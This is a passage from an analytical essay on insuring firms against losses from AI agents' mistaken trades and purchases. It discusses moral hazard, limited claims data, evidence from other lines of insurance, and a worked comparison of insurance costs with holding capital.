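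Insurance also weakens the client's incentive to prevent losses, a problem known as *moral hazard*. In the pricing example, suppose a new control costs $150,000 a year and halves the chance of the $20 million loss. Without insurance, the control saves the firm an average of $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying. With insurance, half of that saving goes to the insurer, so the firm would pay $150,000 to save $100,000. The control is then worth buying only if the insurer cuts the premium by more than $50,000, which it will do only if it can check that the control works.

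An insurer would have had difficulty checking the firms in the cases described earlier. Knight's staff believed that the firm complied with the market access rule, so they would have given the same wrong answer on an insurer's questionnaire. The insurer would have learned more by asking Knight to show that its router stopped after a test order was filled. AXA Rosenberg would not let most of its own employees read its code, let alone an outsider.

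Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. The best example in favour comes from anaesthesia in the United States. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers and anaesthetists pooled their records of malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted the practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably contributed to the fall, but monitoring equipment also improved in those years, and there was no comparison group of similar doctors outside the project.

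Other studies suggest the opposite. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a study of traffic deaths by Cohen and Dehejia, which found strong evidence that insured drivers take more risks. It also cites Baker and Griffith, who call the insurer "the missing monitor" in the title of their work on insurance for company directors. Directors' insurance is the closer comparison for a trading firm because the insurer has to judge how well a company governs itself, while a motor insurer can at least see how often a driver crashes.

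Insurers can be slow to require safeguards. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which checks a second proof of identity, but Trout and colleagues argue that competition for customers kept them from requiring it earlier, when it might have reduced the surge in ransomware attacks that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. Cyber policies also cover only 28 per cent of an insured business's losses in an average breach. If AI insurers compete in the same way, they will probably require hard limits only after several expensive failures.

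Insurers also have little data. An insurer with the 100 clients above would receive about two claims a year. It would take eight years to collect the roughly 16 claims needed to estimate the chance of failure to within about a quarter of its true value, and its clients would have changed models many times by then. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend using performance tests in place of claims data. That is reasonable, but tests can easily miss the rare disasters that matter most to an insurer.

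The most useful evidence on whether AI insurance reduces losses from agents' mistaken trades and purchases would be a record of paid claims, with the cause of each loss. Insurers do not yet have the shared database of AI incidents that Trout and colleagues call for. In a 2026 Gallagher survey cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said that clients had already had losses linked to AI, but this does not show that insurers paid claims for those losses. The cases Rosanes describes are a fraud using faked video calls, a lawsuit over false statements by Google's AI, and the Air Canada chatbot case. None involves an insurance payment for an agent's trade or purchase, so these sources provide no claims record for judging whether the insurance reduces such losses.

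### Holding capital instead

A firm can also insure itself by keeping enough capital to absorb losses. Capital pays for any kind of loss, including trading losses and fines, and the firm does not have to argue with an insurer about what an "AI error" is. The firm keeps the full benefit of preventing losses, so the moral hazard described above does not arise.

Capital is available at once, while insurance can take months to pay. Under Continental's bond, a firm has six months to prove its loss and cannot sue for payment until 60 days after submitting the proof. Knight was short of capital within days, so even a policy that covered its full loss might have paid too late to keep the firm independent.

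But capital is expensive. To replace the $10 million of cover in the pricing example, the firm would have to set aside $10 million that its investors could use elsewhere. At 10 per cent, and including the expected loss, this costs

*$200,000 + 0.10 × ($10 million − $200,000) = $1.18 million a year*

When failures are independent, insurance costs about $245,000 and is a much better choice, because 100 clients share the same $65 million of capital. If all the clients use one model, pooling the risk saves nothing. The premium is also $1.18 million before the insurer adds its expenses and profit, so the firm would do better to hold the capital itself.

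The comparison slightly understates the value of capital, because the same $10 million also protects the firm against other losses, such as a borrower's default. Insurance is worth more where regulators let insured firms hold less capital, a benefit that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki include in its value. An insured firm still needs capital for losses above the policy's limit, which in the example would be $10 million of a $20 million loss.
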